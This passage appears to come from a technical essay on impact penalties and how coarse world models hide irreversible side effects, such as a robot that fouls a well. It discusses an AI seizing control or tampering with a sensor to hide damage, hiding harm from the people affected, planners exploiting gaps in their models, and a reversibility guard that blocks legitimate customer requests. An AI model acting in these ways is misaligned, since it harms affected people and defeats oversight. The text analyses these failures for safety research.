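A small calculation suggests why. If the only feature is whether the robot is pushing, the best prediction is the average penalty for a push. Suppose that average is 2. A direct route takes 10 pushes, three of them over a rug at 10 each, and a detour takes 12 pushes and avoids the rug. The true penalties are 30 and 0, but the predicted ones are 20 and 24, so the learned penalty favours the route over the rug. For the car, the model predicts the same penalty for driving fast anywhere, so using its slack to slow down at a puddle lowers the predicted penalty no more than using it on a dry stretch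 of road.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the missing features can make the feedback in this experiment contradictory, because the same recorded action brings a penalty of 10 on one occasion and none on another. A designer could take this as a sign that the state is missing something. But the contradiction appears only because whoever gives the feedback knows about the rug, and nobody in the tank example reports on the well.

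Saisubramanian and colleagues also adapted relative reachability to their setting by computing the deviation using a learned model of the damage. This version did poorly no matter how much feedback the agent received. With a perfect model of the damage, it did much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. The penalty therefore depends heavily on its model, but the learned model failed because it predicted poorly, not because it lacked a variable.

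Changing the environment worked better. A second agent, standing in for a human user, watches sample runs, estimates the damage and picks from a list of modifications, such as moving a vase or putting a protective sheet over the rug. In the box world, this agent needed at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route, even though the robot's state still had no entry for the surface. On the driving task, trying every modification prevented all damage after ten sample runs, provided that the car's result on its task was allowed to be up to 25 percent worse. In the same way, a plant manager who knew about the well could put a lock on the tank's dump valve without adding the well to the robot's model.

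Products already on the market show similar omissions. In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two cases, neither of which involved an impact penalty. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, which spread the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia.

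### Penalties on a compressed view

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility on SafeLife, a game with a much larger world than these grids. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones, while fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 points.

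Training had three stages. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images, and Turner and colleagues used these to train an encoder that reduces each image to one number. For the next million steps, a network learned how well the agent could do if that number were its reward. For the final 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the real task's reward minus a penalty for changing this attainable value. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

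| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with random new cells appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by only a quarter on the last. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels, usually eight per set. In separate runs, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

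The encoder may have discarded the feature that the side-effect score measures. Before training it, Turner and colleagues shrank the game's colour images and converted them to brightness values. Fragile cells are green, so the encoder might be unable to distinguish them from cells of another colour with the same brightness. Reducing the image to one number discards far more information.

The penalty may have worked anyway because the rest of the learning used the game's full internal state. Although the auxiliary reward was coarse, the estimate of how much of it the agent could still earn drew on that full state. If destroying a green pattern changes how the agent can later affect the screen's brightness, the penalty can reflect that change. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of many rewards, which would also explain why one arbitrary reward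 was enough. Polluting the well does not affect the tank or the container, so a reward based on those two would miss the pollution even with a perfect simulator.

Turner and colleagues tried encoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions, and in most settings side effects increased with the number of dimensions. Adding auxiliary rewards also didn't help, and the agent did poorly with four or eight of them. These runs don't show that coarse models are safer, because the more detailed rewards were also harder to learn, and the penalty is worse when the values used to compute it are learned badly.

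They also tested a cruder penalty, which needs no encoder and counts every cell that differs from the start of the game. On two of the tasks without random new cells, it led to fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty, but also to less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. The two penalties differ in what they measure as well as in their level of detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

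When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Nothing in the results suggests that a heavier penalty pushed it toward hidden damage. Unlike the robot in the four-state tank, it apparently found no way to earn reward without being penalized.

### The ostrich effect

There is clearer evidence that a planner can favor the less detailed parts of its model. Baum, Nicholson and Dix (2012), in *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning*, vary the model's level of detail from place to place. A robot has to cross a 10-by-10 grid divided by walls with three doors. To save computation, the model records a door's state, open or closed, only when the robot is close to it.

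All three doors start closed, and an attempt to open one succeeds 10 percent of the time. When the robot moves from a place where the model leaves out a door's state to one where the model includes it, the model assigns a 50 percent chance that the door is open. The best plan in the model is therefore to walk up to the door and, if it is closed, to walk away and come back for another 50 percent chance. The real door is still closed every time, so the robot walks back and forth forever.

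Baum and colleagues call this the *ostrich effect*. The robot loses 1 point for every step before it reaches the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99999. The planner estimated the value of its plan at about −19.0, better than the −27.5 of the best possible plan. The true value was −100,000, the score for never reaching the goal. The averaged model of the box in the corner had the same error, because it treated every pull as a new chance to move a box that was permanently stuck.

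Baum and colleagues make the level of detail uniform around each decision. When the planner chooses an action, it checks whether the model leaves out a door in any of the states that could follow. If so, it averages over that door in all of them, so that no option looks better because the model describes it in less detail. The planner may then fail to settle on a plan if the detailed region is too small, so they combine this with *refinement*, which adds detail during planning. One method adds it where a variable changes the chosen action, and another adds it in the places the robot is likely to visit.

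The table gives averages over ten runs, including two harder problems in which the robot must first fetch keys.

| Problem | Refinement | Share of full state space | Estimated value | True value | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doors | where actions differ | 14% | −22.5 | −27.5 | 10 |
| Three doors | both methods | 85% | −27.5 | −27.5 | 10 |
| Doors, one key carried at a time | where actions differ | 5% | −37,512 | −100,000 | 0 |
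| Doors, one key carried at a time | both methods | 72% | −20,064 | −20,064 | 8 |
| Doors, several keys carried at once | where actions differ | 2% | −25,016 | −100,000 | 0 |
| Doors, several keys carried at once | both methods | 46% | −30,043 | −30,043 | 7 |

With the fix and the kind of refinement that adds less detail, the robot always got through the doors, but the estimates remained too optimistic. They were accurate only when the planner added detail in the places the robot was likely to visit, which took up a much larger share of the full state space. Baum and colleagues don't report results for the fix without refinement, so the improvement from −100,000 to −27.5 combines the effects of both.

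The planner had no impact penalty and the robot did no lasting damage, but the experiment does show that the planner preferred plans that exploit a gap in the model. It chose the plan because the false estimate made that plan look better than anything possible in the real world.

### Irreversible outcomes in learned models

Many recent robots plan with a *latent world model*, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how actions will change that embedding. The planner searches for actions whose predicted embedding is close to that of a goal image. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* that this method can fail badly if some outcomes are permanent.

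In one example, a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a patch of ice, or in 20 by going around it. Halfway across, it falls through with probability 0.5 and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time over the ice is $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 50 = 30$ steps, so the 20-step detour is better. But a network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of crossing and falling, which matches neither outcome. A robot that has fallen through may also be close to the goal, so the planner can rate it above one that is safely on its way around.

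A better distance measure doesn't help if it is symmetric. Let $z$ be the embedding of the robot on the ice, $z'$ its embedding after the fall and $g$ the goal. Falling takes at most one step, so $d(z, z') \le 1$. If distances are the same in both directions, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(z', g) \;\le\; d(z', z) + d(z, g) \;\le\; 1 + d(z, g).$$

When the distance between two states is the same in both directions, a permanent fall can add at most one step to the estimated time. Chowdhury and colleagues use an asymmetric distance instead, which they train to be at most 1 between consecutive frames of a recording and as large as possible otherwise. No recording shows a robot climbing out of the ice, so training can make the distance from the fallen state large. Their planner also samples eight possible futures for each plan and can change course after an observation. On nine simulated tasks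 with irreversible outcomes, it had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared.

The asymmetric distance still depends on what the encoder keeps. If the encoder gave a trapped robot and a safe one the same embedding, their distances to every goal would be identical. Recordings of safe robots moving on would keep those distances short, so the learned model would also contain a false return path for the trapped robot.

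Two other papers find a similar gap between predicting well and planning well. According to *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), closeness in the latent space can make infeasible states look promising, and training the model on which states the robot can reach within a given number of actions helps. In the experiments of *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), picking the model with the lowest prediction error selected against the property that planning requires. The flaw did no harm over short horizons, so a brief test would have missed it.

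In all this work, the irreversible outcome also makes the task fail, so a designer who counts failures will eventually notice it. But a robot that fouls the well still completes its task of emptying the tank, so counting failures would not reveal the damage.

### Language-model agents and trap reads

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 short stories in which looking something up can take away an agent's options. Evaluations of language-model agents usually treat lookups as harmless, apart from the time or money they take. In the stories, the agent may read a few records and then travel back in time once, usually to make a single change. Under the "lock" rule, whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that probably never got onto its van. The agent can go back and load the head, unless it has already looked at a photo that shows the head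 still in the hall. Looking at the photo lowers the chance of success from 100 to 30 percent.

In 30 of the stories, the best plan leaves one such record, the trap, unread. Zhang ran five models 12 times on each story and compared the lock rule with an "info" rule under which reading has no consequences.

| Model | Trap reads, info rule | Trap reads, lock rule | Trap reads, lock rule with notes | Success, info rule | Success, lock rule |
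|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 94% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 94% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 73% | 45% |
| Best possible | – | 0% | 0% | 94% | 91% |

The note under each record states what reading that record would lock. A vaguer note, with the warning that reading the record "can make some changes impossible", worked about as well for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, reducing their trap reads to between 1 and 6 percent. Giving the same reminder once, as part of the rule, prevented only a third to a half of their trap reads. These three models can evidently work out what a record locks, but they often don't do so before reading it. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

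This is a failure to notice, not model exploitation. The agents gain nothing from a trap read, and it lowers their only score, success at the task. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet also understood the rule. After a trap read had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it in about two fifths of cases, but only when no plan could succeed any more, and it nearly always said that the attempt would fail. In the samples of replies that Zhang read, Haiku and Sonnet mostly described the trap as a way to find out which change to make. In one story, Haiku correctly worked out that travelling at once would succeed with probability 0.6 and that one possible result of reading would ruin the task. It then read the record anyway without comparing the two options, and its chance of success fell to 0.3.

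The agents also did not simply read too much. In 15 other stories, the best plan requires reading a record that locks nothing the agent needs. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read that record in 89 to 99 percent of runs. In the same stories, Luna and Sonnet read a different, harmful record in about a quarter of runs.

An impact penalty could fail in the same way the agents did. If its world model treats reading as an action that changes nothing, the states before and after a trap read lie in the same cell, so the penalty for losing the option is zero. A planner would then have a reason to prefer such reads only if they helped with the task or avoided some other penalty. Zhang's stories don't test this.

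The exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule, Sonnet's trap reads rose by another 21 percentage points, while Luna's fell. The stories are also artificial, and real tasks seldom state so plainly that looking has a downside. Zhang suggests that a warning in each tool's description may work better than one general warning in an agent's instructions, but notes that Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found no measurable benefit from such hints in a test of tool use.

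## Choosing an abstraction that does not hide losses

Anyone who computes an impact penalty on a simplified model has to decide which states to merge. The strictest common standard is *bisimulation*, which allows states to be merged only if their futures match. It rules out the false return path in the box example but not the hidden damage to the well.

### Matching futures

An abstraction map $\phi$ is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same cell satisfy

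$$r(s_1, a) = r(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{z \in c'} p(z \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{z \in c'} p(z \mid s_2, a)$$

for every action $a$ and every cell $c'$. Each action then earns the same reward in both states and has the same chance of leading to any given cell. The weights in Abel's averaged model no longer matter, because the average is over equal numbers. The match also carries over from one step to the next, so the best chance of ever reaching a cell is the same from every member. If the abstract model contains a way back to a cell, the agent can really take it.

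In the box example, a pull moves the box away from the wall but not out of the corner. A bisimulation therefore assigns the two positions to different abstract states, and the penalty for pushing the box into the corner stays at $2/3$.

In the waste tank example, by contrast, an exact bisimulation can still miss the damage to the well. A standard algorithm finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with a few cells and splitting any whose members behave differently. If the designer specifies only the tank's level, the algorithm starts with two cells, "full" and "empty". The truck works in only some full states, depending on the container, so the algorithm splits the full cell by container. Refilling now leads from different empty states to different cells, so the algorithm splits the empty cell too. Every action then has the same effect on all members of a cell, so the algorithm stops with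 an exact bisimulation of four states. It has added the container, which the designer did not specify, but it never separates clean wells from fouled ones, because the well affects neither the tank nor the container. The model's penalty for dumping is therefore still 0.

The outcome depends on which features the designer labels at the start. If the designer also labels each state by the condition of the well, the algorithm ends up with all eight states. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) defines an abstraction as merging two states only if they have the same labels. Bisimulation can then find every variable that influences a labelled feature, but the designer still has to choose the labels.

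Looser standards can reintroduce false return paths. Abel surveys several that lose no reward on the task, such as merging states with the same optimal action and value. If the box isn't in the way of the robot's next job, this standard can merge a state where the box is retrievable with one where it is stuck. Abel also describes an approximate form of bisimulation, due to Dean and Givan, in which the transition probabilities and rewards of merged states may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose a pull frees a wedged box 1 percent of the time and never frees a jammed one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two states can be merged. But a robot that keeps pulling will eventually free the wedged box and never the jammed one, so the undiscounted chances of recovery are 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are about 0.08 and 0, so the approximation is much safer if the penalty uses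 discounting.

In software verification, a correct proof can rest on an abstraction that tracks too little. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write formal specifications for 500 real software issues and check code against them. One fix had to return one string for an invalid date and a different string if a number in the date was too large. The model's specification merged the two errors into a single outcome and left out the returned text. The verifier accepted it, but would also have accepted code that returned the wrong string.

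Three AI judges with access to the correct fix all rejected this specification. In the same run, 48.6 percent of specifications failed the judges' test of whether they captured the required behaviour, while each of the other four properties checked failed in only 3 to 11 percent of cases. Ma and colleagues call a coarse abstraction "a smaller claim, correctly proved", which a verifier would not report as an error. A wrong string is a bug and not permanent damage, but the same kind of merge hides both it and the well.

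### Cautious estimates of the way back

When a bisimulation is impractical, a designer can still merge states into cells but be stricter about the transitions between them. An impact penalty needs both an overestimate and an underestimate of what a system can do. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) gets the overestimate from may-transitions, which at least one state in a cell can make, and the underestimate from must-transitions, which every state in the cell can make.

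Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, give an example based on a real bug they found. A controller raises and lowers an aircraft's landing gear. If the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever still set to "retract". It then enters a state that it can't leave, and the crew can't lower the gear until someone turns the controller off and on again. To rule this out, an engineer would check that from every reachable state, the controller can still reach some state with the gear down. In the notation of temporal logic, this is

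$$\mathbf{AG}\,[\,\mathbf{EF}\,[\text{gear down}]\,]$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "always, on every path" and $\mathbf{EF}$ means "eventually, on some path".

The "some path" part is the problem, because a path built from may-transitions might not exist in the world. Piribauer and Zschuppe illustrate this with a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Suppose it starts at 0 and the abstraction merges all positive numbers into one state, "positive". The abstract model then contains a three-step path from 0 to "positive", to "positive" again and back to 0, but the real counter can return to 0 only after an even number of steps.

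For the same reason, the usual verification method, which refines an abstraction whenever it produces a false counterexample, can't check recoverability. Onderka and Ratschan use a method that returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and add detail when the answer is unknown. They do this by splitting the system's inputs, such as the position of the lever, whereas earlier versions split abstract states. In the landing-gear example, splitting the first input after the restart is enough to prove that the bug exists, although someone or something has to pick the right input.

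An impact penalty can treat "unknown" as a loss. Let $R_{\text{may}}$ be reachability computed with all may-transitions, and $R_{\text{must}}$ reachability computed with must-transitions only. If $c'$ is the baseline cell and $c$ the current one, a cautious version of relative reachability for deterministic worlds is

$$d_{\text{cautious}}(c; c') = \frac{1}{|S_\phi|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R_{\text{may}}(c'; x) - R_{\text{must}}(c; x),\, 0\big)$$

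where $x$ runs over the cells. The first term is a generous estimate of the options in the baseline, and the second is a strict estimate of the options that remain. The true values lie between them, so the formula never understates how much harder it has become to reach a cell. The designer can predict damage with the same caution by assuming that an action has the worst result it could have from any member of the cell.

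The coarse model of the box has one cell for the open position and one, "at the wall", for both the retrievable box and the stuck one. If the baseline is the open position, the robot can reach both cells from there. From "at the wall", it can certainly stay in that cell, but the transition back to the open position isn't a must-transition because it fails from the corner. The penalty for pushing the box into the corner is therefore $(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2$, whereas the may-transition model gave 0.

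The penalty for leaving the box by the wall is also $1/2$, even though the robot could pull it back at any time. In the gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalized agents took a longer path to avoid pushing the box into a corner. If both paths ended in the cell "at the wall", they would have the same penalty, and the agents would take the shorter path and jam the box. A cautious penalty gives the robot a reason to keep the box in the open, but no reason to choose the better of two plans that end in the same cell.

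A stepwise baseline has the same problem. Once the box is at the wall, the current and baseline cells are the same, and the formula gives a penalty of $1/2$ for pushing the box into the corner. The zero-penalty proof no longer applies, because the formula computes the two lists of values in different ways. But the penalty for standing still is also $1/2$, so the penalty still does not discourage pushing.

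The designer can solve this by making the model more detailed near possible losses. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies planners that save time by ignoring some outcomes of their actions. When an ignored outcome occurs, the agent has to stop and replan, possibly in a state that people have marked as dangerous to stop in. The paper recommends using a more detailed model in the states that lead to these risky ones. For the box, the designer could split the cell at the wall, where may- and must-transitions differ, and leave the rest of the room coarse.

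None of this changes the well example, because in the four-state model of the tank, every action has the same effect from every state in a cell. The may- and must-transitions therefore coincide, and the penalty for dumping remains 0.

### Twenty billion questions

A designer who can't tell which variables matter could try to track a very large number of them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes this under the heading "Twenty billion questions". It subtracts a weighted penalty $R$ from the task score, as the later formula of Krakovna and colleagues does. The baseline is a world in which the AI never turns on. To make this precise, the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't.

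The designer then lists millions or billions of varied quantities. Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each possible world $w$, the vector $V_w$ contains the values of all these quantities, and worlds with the same vector share a cell. The penalty is

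$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|,$$

the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. Nobody has to measure the quantities, because the AI itself estimates the probabilities. The list must exclude anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but it can include the electricity use of the whole county.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that hiding a large effect should quickly get harder as the list grows. With $n$ yes-or-no quantities there are $2^n$ cells, and a plan has to meet the constraints on all the quantities at once to keep the penalty low. In the tank example, the designer would only need to list something that a fouled well affects, such as sales of bottled water or visits to the local hospital, and would not have to think of the well itself. With billions of quantities on the list, nearly all important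 things would influence at least one.

However, the maximum in the formula works against this argument. Suppose the list does include the well, along with 30 other quantities that the robot doesn't affect, each equally likely to take either of two values. Any one combination of values has a probability of at most $2^{-30}$. If the robot is certain to foul a well that would otherwise stay clean, the penalty is only $2^{-30}$, or about a billionth, and every further quantity of this kind halves it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. For example, half the sum of the differences would be 1 here, however many such quantities the designer added.

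Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the listed quantities to whatever values it wants, but they intend the penalty to stop the AI before it gets that far. Critics also object that the penalty may itself be a motive for taking control. Just by running, the AI changes countless small things, and some of these changes grow. An AI that wants the world to look as if nobody had turned it on might use enormous power to force the listed quantities back to their expected values. Giving some quantities more weight than others would not remove this motive.

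How serious this is depends partly on what the AI can predict. The penalty compares probabilities. If the AI's activation might move a hurricane but nobody can predict where, the probabilities hardly differ and the AI has little to correct. A better forecaster would find more differences to correct. A less ambitious system could also cheat on a small scale. If the list included the reading from a water-quality sensor at the tap, the robot could dump the waste and tamper with the sensor.

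More detail can also obscure the effects that matter. If a designer gives an attainable utility penalty random reward functions over a fully detailed state, most of them will depend on things like the positions of air molecules. Suppose one of 1,000 auxiliary rewards depends on the well, and dumping the waste lowers its attainable value by 1. Either way of emptying the tank also stirs the air, which changes each of the other 999 attainable values by 0.1. The average change is then 0.0999 for the truck and 0.1009 for the dump. If the dump earns 10 and the truck 8, the penalty weight must exceed 2,000 before the truck scores higher. At that weight, the truck's penalty is about 200, which is more than the 8 it earns, so the robot does nothing.

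A coarser view ignores the air molecules, since states that differ only in them look the same to the agent. But an agent limited to human senses might also miss an odourless poisonous gas, and then its penalty would not count the gas. No level of detail is right for everything, because the designer wants to ignore some arrangements of molecules in the air and not others, and that choice depends on what people value. An impact penalty can still be worthwhile if making this partial choice is easier than fully describing human values.

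### Goals instead of states

Turner, who developed attainable utility, thinks this discussion starts from the wrong question. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argues that people judge how big a deal something is by how it affects their ability to get what they want, not by comparing descriptions of the world. Losing one's keys or being locked in a room changes little physically but matters a great deal to the person. An impact requires a physical difference, but many physical differences have no impact. The positions of air molecules, for example, don't affect anybody's goals, so on this account they aren't a problem.

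This account correctly treats fouling the well as a loss, since the townspeople lose the ability to drink from it. But a designer who wants to turn the account into a penalty still needs a model that represents the loss. Turner writes in a note to the post that the model can't treat everything as a single state, but that any other model will do "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". The four-state model doesn't meet this condition.

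A commenter on the post raised the related problem that people's goals are about things in their own model of the world, so a penalty might preserve what they believe they can attain instead of what they can actually attain. If the townspeople never find out that the well is fouled, their estimate of their prospects stays the same, so an AI with such a penalty would have a reason to keep them from finding out. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use directly as an objective. He presents the post's explanation of why people find things impactful as separate from the question of what to build.

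The penalty that Turner and colleagues tested measures the agent's own prospects, not the townspeople's. Its supporters hope it can work without a careful choice of variables, because gaining a lot of power improves an agent's prospects on almost any goal. That may hold for an AI that tries to take over the world, but the robot at the tank neither gains nor loses power by fouling the well.

### Asking before changing anything

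An agent could avoid every change that nobody has approved, instead of estimating how bad each change is. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into three groups. The agent may change *free* features, must never change *locked* ones, and doesn't know whether the user would mind changes to *unknown* ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, so it considers only plans that keep every locked and unknown feature at its starting value throughout.

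Asking about every unknown feature would annoy the user, so the agent first works out which answers could matter. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch as fast as it safely can. Its best plan with nothing locked crosses a clean carpet, so the carpet is relevant. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves a box and opens a door, so that box and door are relevant too. The algorithm keeps locking combinations of relevant features until it finds no new ones. It ends with the carpet, two boxes and one door, so the robot never asks about a third box and another door that no optimal plan would touch.

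If the agent can ask only one question, about at most $k$ features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. In simulations on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a "revertible" status for features such as doors, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end. An impact penalty on irreversible effects is meant to allow something close to this.

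Suppose the robot at the tank uses this method with the eight-state model, and that the truck earns 10 and the dump 9. The tank's level is free, and the container and the well are unknown. Both unknown features are relevant, because the robot would use the truck if nothing were locked and would dump if only the container were locked. If each question covers one feature, asking about the container has a maximum regret of 9, reached if the user would refuse a change to the container but allow a fouled well. Asking about the well has a maximum regret of 10, reached if the user would allow the change to the container but refuse a fouled well. The robot therefore asks about the container. It uses the truck if the user agrees and does nothing if the user refuses.

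If the model omits the well, dumping appears to change only the tank's level, which is free. The robot then has an apparently safe plan worth 9 before it asks anything. It still asks about the container, because the truck is worth 10, but if the user says no, it dumps the waste. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete model, and their method cannot protect a feature that the model lacks. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), has the same limit. Its agent starts without a safe plan and asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds one or proves that none exists.

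People can give feedback on behaviour as well as on lists of features. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) discusses demonstrations, corrections, rankings and facial expressions as sources of information. Someone watching the robot can object to an effect that its model leaves out. But the paper defines negative side effects as immediate, and a person standing by the tank would see nothing wrong if the pollution took 50 steps to reach the taps.

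### Effects that leave the model

A model's designer may not know where an effect ends up but still know that it leaves the part of the world the model describes. A cautious rule is to count every such effect as irreversible. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply this rule to language-model agents that act through software tools, for example by changing bookings in an airline's database. Before each call that would change data, their system looks for a way to undo it in a list that a person has written for each set of tools. The list assigns every tool one or more of five relations:

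| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | $w$ |
| The call is reversible under a stated condition | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for the call, at some loss $\ell$ | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| The call uses something up for good | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here $w$ is the list-writer's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1, and $\ell$ stands for costs such as a cancellation fee. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. It also blocks any call it can't find a complete way to undo, so a tool with no undo entry is blocked by default.

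Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks in three domains, with 150 runs for each combination. The table shows how much adding the system changed each model's average task reward.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
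| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

Rewards rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models did better on airline tasks, where a mistaken booking can be hard to undo. The two strongest did worse there, and five of the six did worse in retail, where GPT-OSS-120B's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The retail calls blocked most often were returns, exchanges and cancellations, all because of effects outside the system. Customers often have good reason to ask for these, so the rule probably blocked a lot of legitimate work.

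The gains on airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues kept only the first relation in the table. The airline list has no tools of that kind, so the system blocked nearly every call that would change data. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in its own test. A weak agent may score better if it makes fewer changes. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage the system prevented.

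One clear advantage of the rule in the tank example is that a person writing the list could mark dumping as an effect outside the system because the waste leaves the site, without knowing about the nearby well. But the truck also takes waste off the site, so the system would block both plans until someone made an exception for the truck.

The list can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues warn that if it omits an irreversible relation but keeps a positive one, the system may approve a call it should block. Suppose the person writing the list thinks only about the tank and the container, and records that refilling reverses dumping and that the truck uses up a container permanently. If both entries have full confidence, dumping scores 1 and the truck scores 0, so the system approves the dump and blocks the truck.

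## Searching for hidden-effect plans as an audit

A strong planner tends to find the gaps in its world model whether or not the designer wants it to. Before anyone relies on the penalty, the designer can deliberately search for plans that score as harmless but do permanent damage. This *audit* needs a *reference model* to check the plans against, which can be a more detailed model, a simulator or a real test site. For the waste tank, the eight-state model can serve as the reference for the four-state model because it includes the well.

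### What to search for

Let $d_\phi(\pi)$ be the abstract penalty for a plan $\pi$, and $d(\pi)$ the penalty that the same formula gives in the reference model. The audit looks for the plan that solves

$$\max_\pi \; d(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\phi(\pi) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small threshold. The solution is the most damaging plan that the abstract penalty lets through.

The threshold $\tau$ should be low enough that a penalty below it hardly affects the planner's choice. Such a penalty lowers a plan's score by at most $\beta\tau$, so the threshold should be lower when the weight $\beta$ is higher. But a low threshold can exclude plans the designer would want to see. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the abstract penalty for dumping is about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.05 excludes it. The search then has to find the longer plan of dumping the waste and refilling the tank, which has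 an abstract penalty of exactly zero.

The designer can instead drop the threshold and maximize the gap $d(\pi) - d_\phi(\pi)$, which also finds plans whose abstract penalty is substantial but still far too low. However, relative reachability is an average over all states, and the two models have different numbers of states, so the same loss can give two different values. Suppose a robot can put a vase in any of nine places or break it permanently. A reference model that records the vase's position has ten states, and breaking the vase leaves only one of them reachable, so the penalty is $9/10$. A model that records only whether the vase is intact has two states and gives a penalty of $1/2$. The gap is 0.4, even though the simpler model records the breakage.

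One remedy is to compare the models state by state. Let $\ell(s)$ be the loss in reachability of a concrete state $s$ in the reference model, and $\ell_\phi(\phi(s))$ the loss for its cell in the abstract model. The *hidden loss* of a plan is then

$$h(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\ell(s) - \ell_\phi(\phi(s)),\, 0\big).$$

For the broken vase, $h$ is 0 because all nine lost states belong to the cell "intact", which is also lost in the abstract model.

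### From a bad plan to a better model

The reference model has to include things that don't matter for the task, since designers usually leave those out. It can be too slow for planning and still be useful for checking individual plans. For example, a plant manager could let the robot try a few plans on a spare tank and have a laboratory test the water nearby.

If the reference model is small, a model checker can go through every plan. In a larger one, the planner can do the search if the designer replaces its reward with the concrete loss and forbids plans whose penalty is above the threshold. The designer could also train a policy for the same objective by trial and error. If the reference model is too slow for these searches, the planner can collect many different low-penalty plans in the abstract model, and the designer can check only those in the reference model.

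The easiest way to search is to run the ordinary planner at several penalty weights. The designer learns nothing at a weight of 1, because the robot uses the truck, but at a weight of 4 the robot dumps the waste.

The designer then replays each plan in the reference model from the actual starting state. The replay should continue after the plan ends, because the pollution may take 50 steps to reach the taps.

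A replay shows what has changed but not whether the change is permanent. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that one recorded run can prove that a bad event happens, but proving that a good event never will happen takes a formal argument. To establish that the well will stay fouled, the designer has to search for a way to clean it. Failure to find one proves that the loss is permanent only if this second search covered every possibility.

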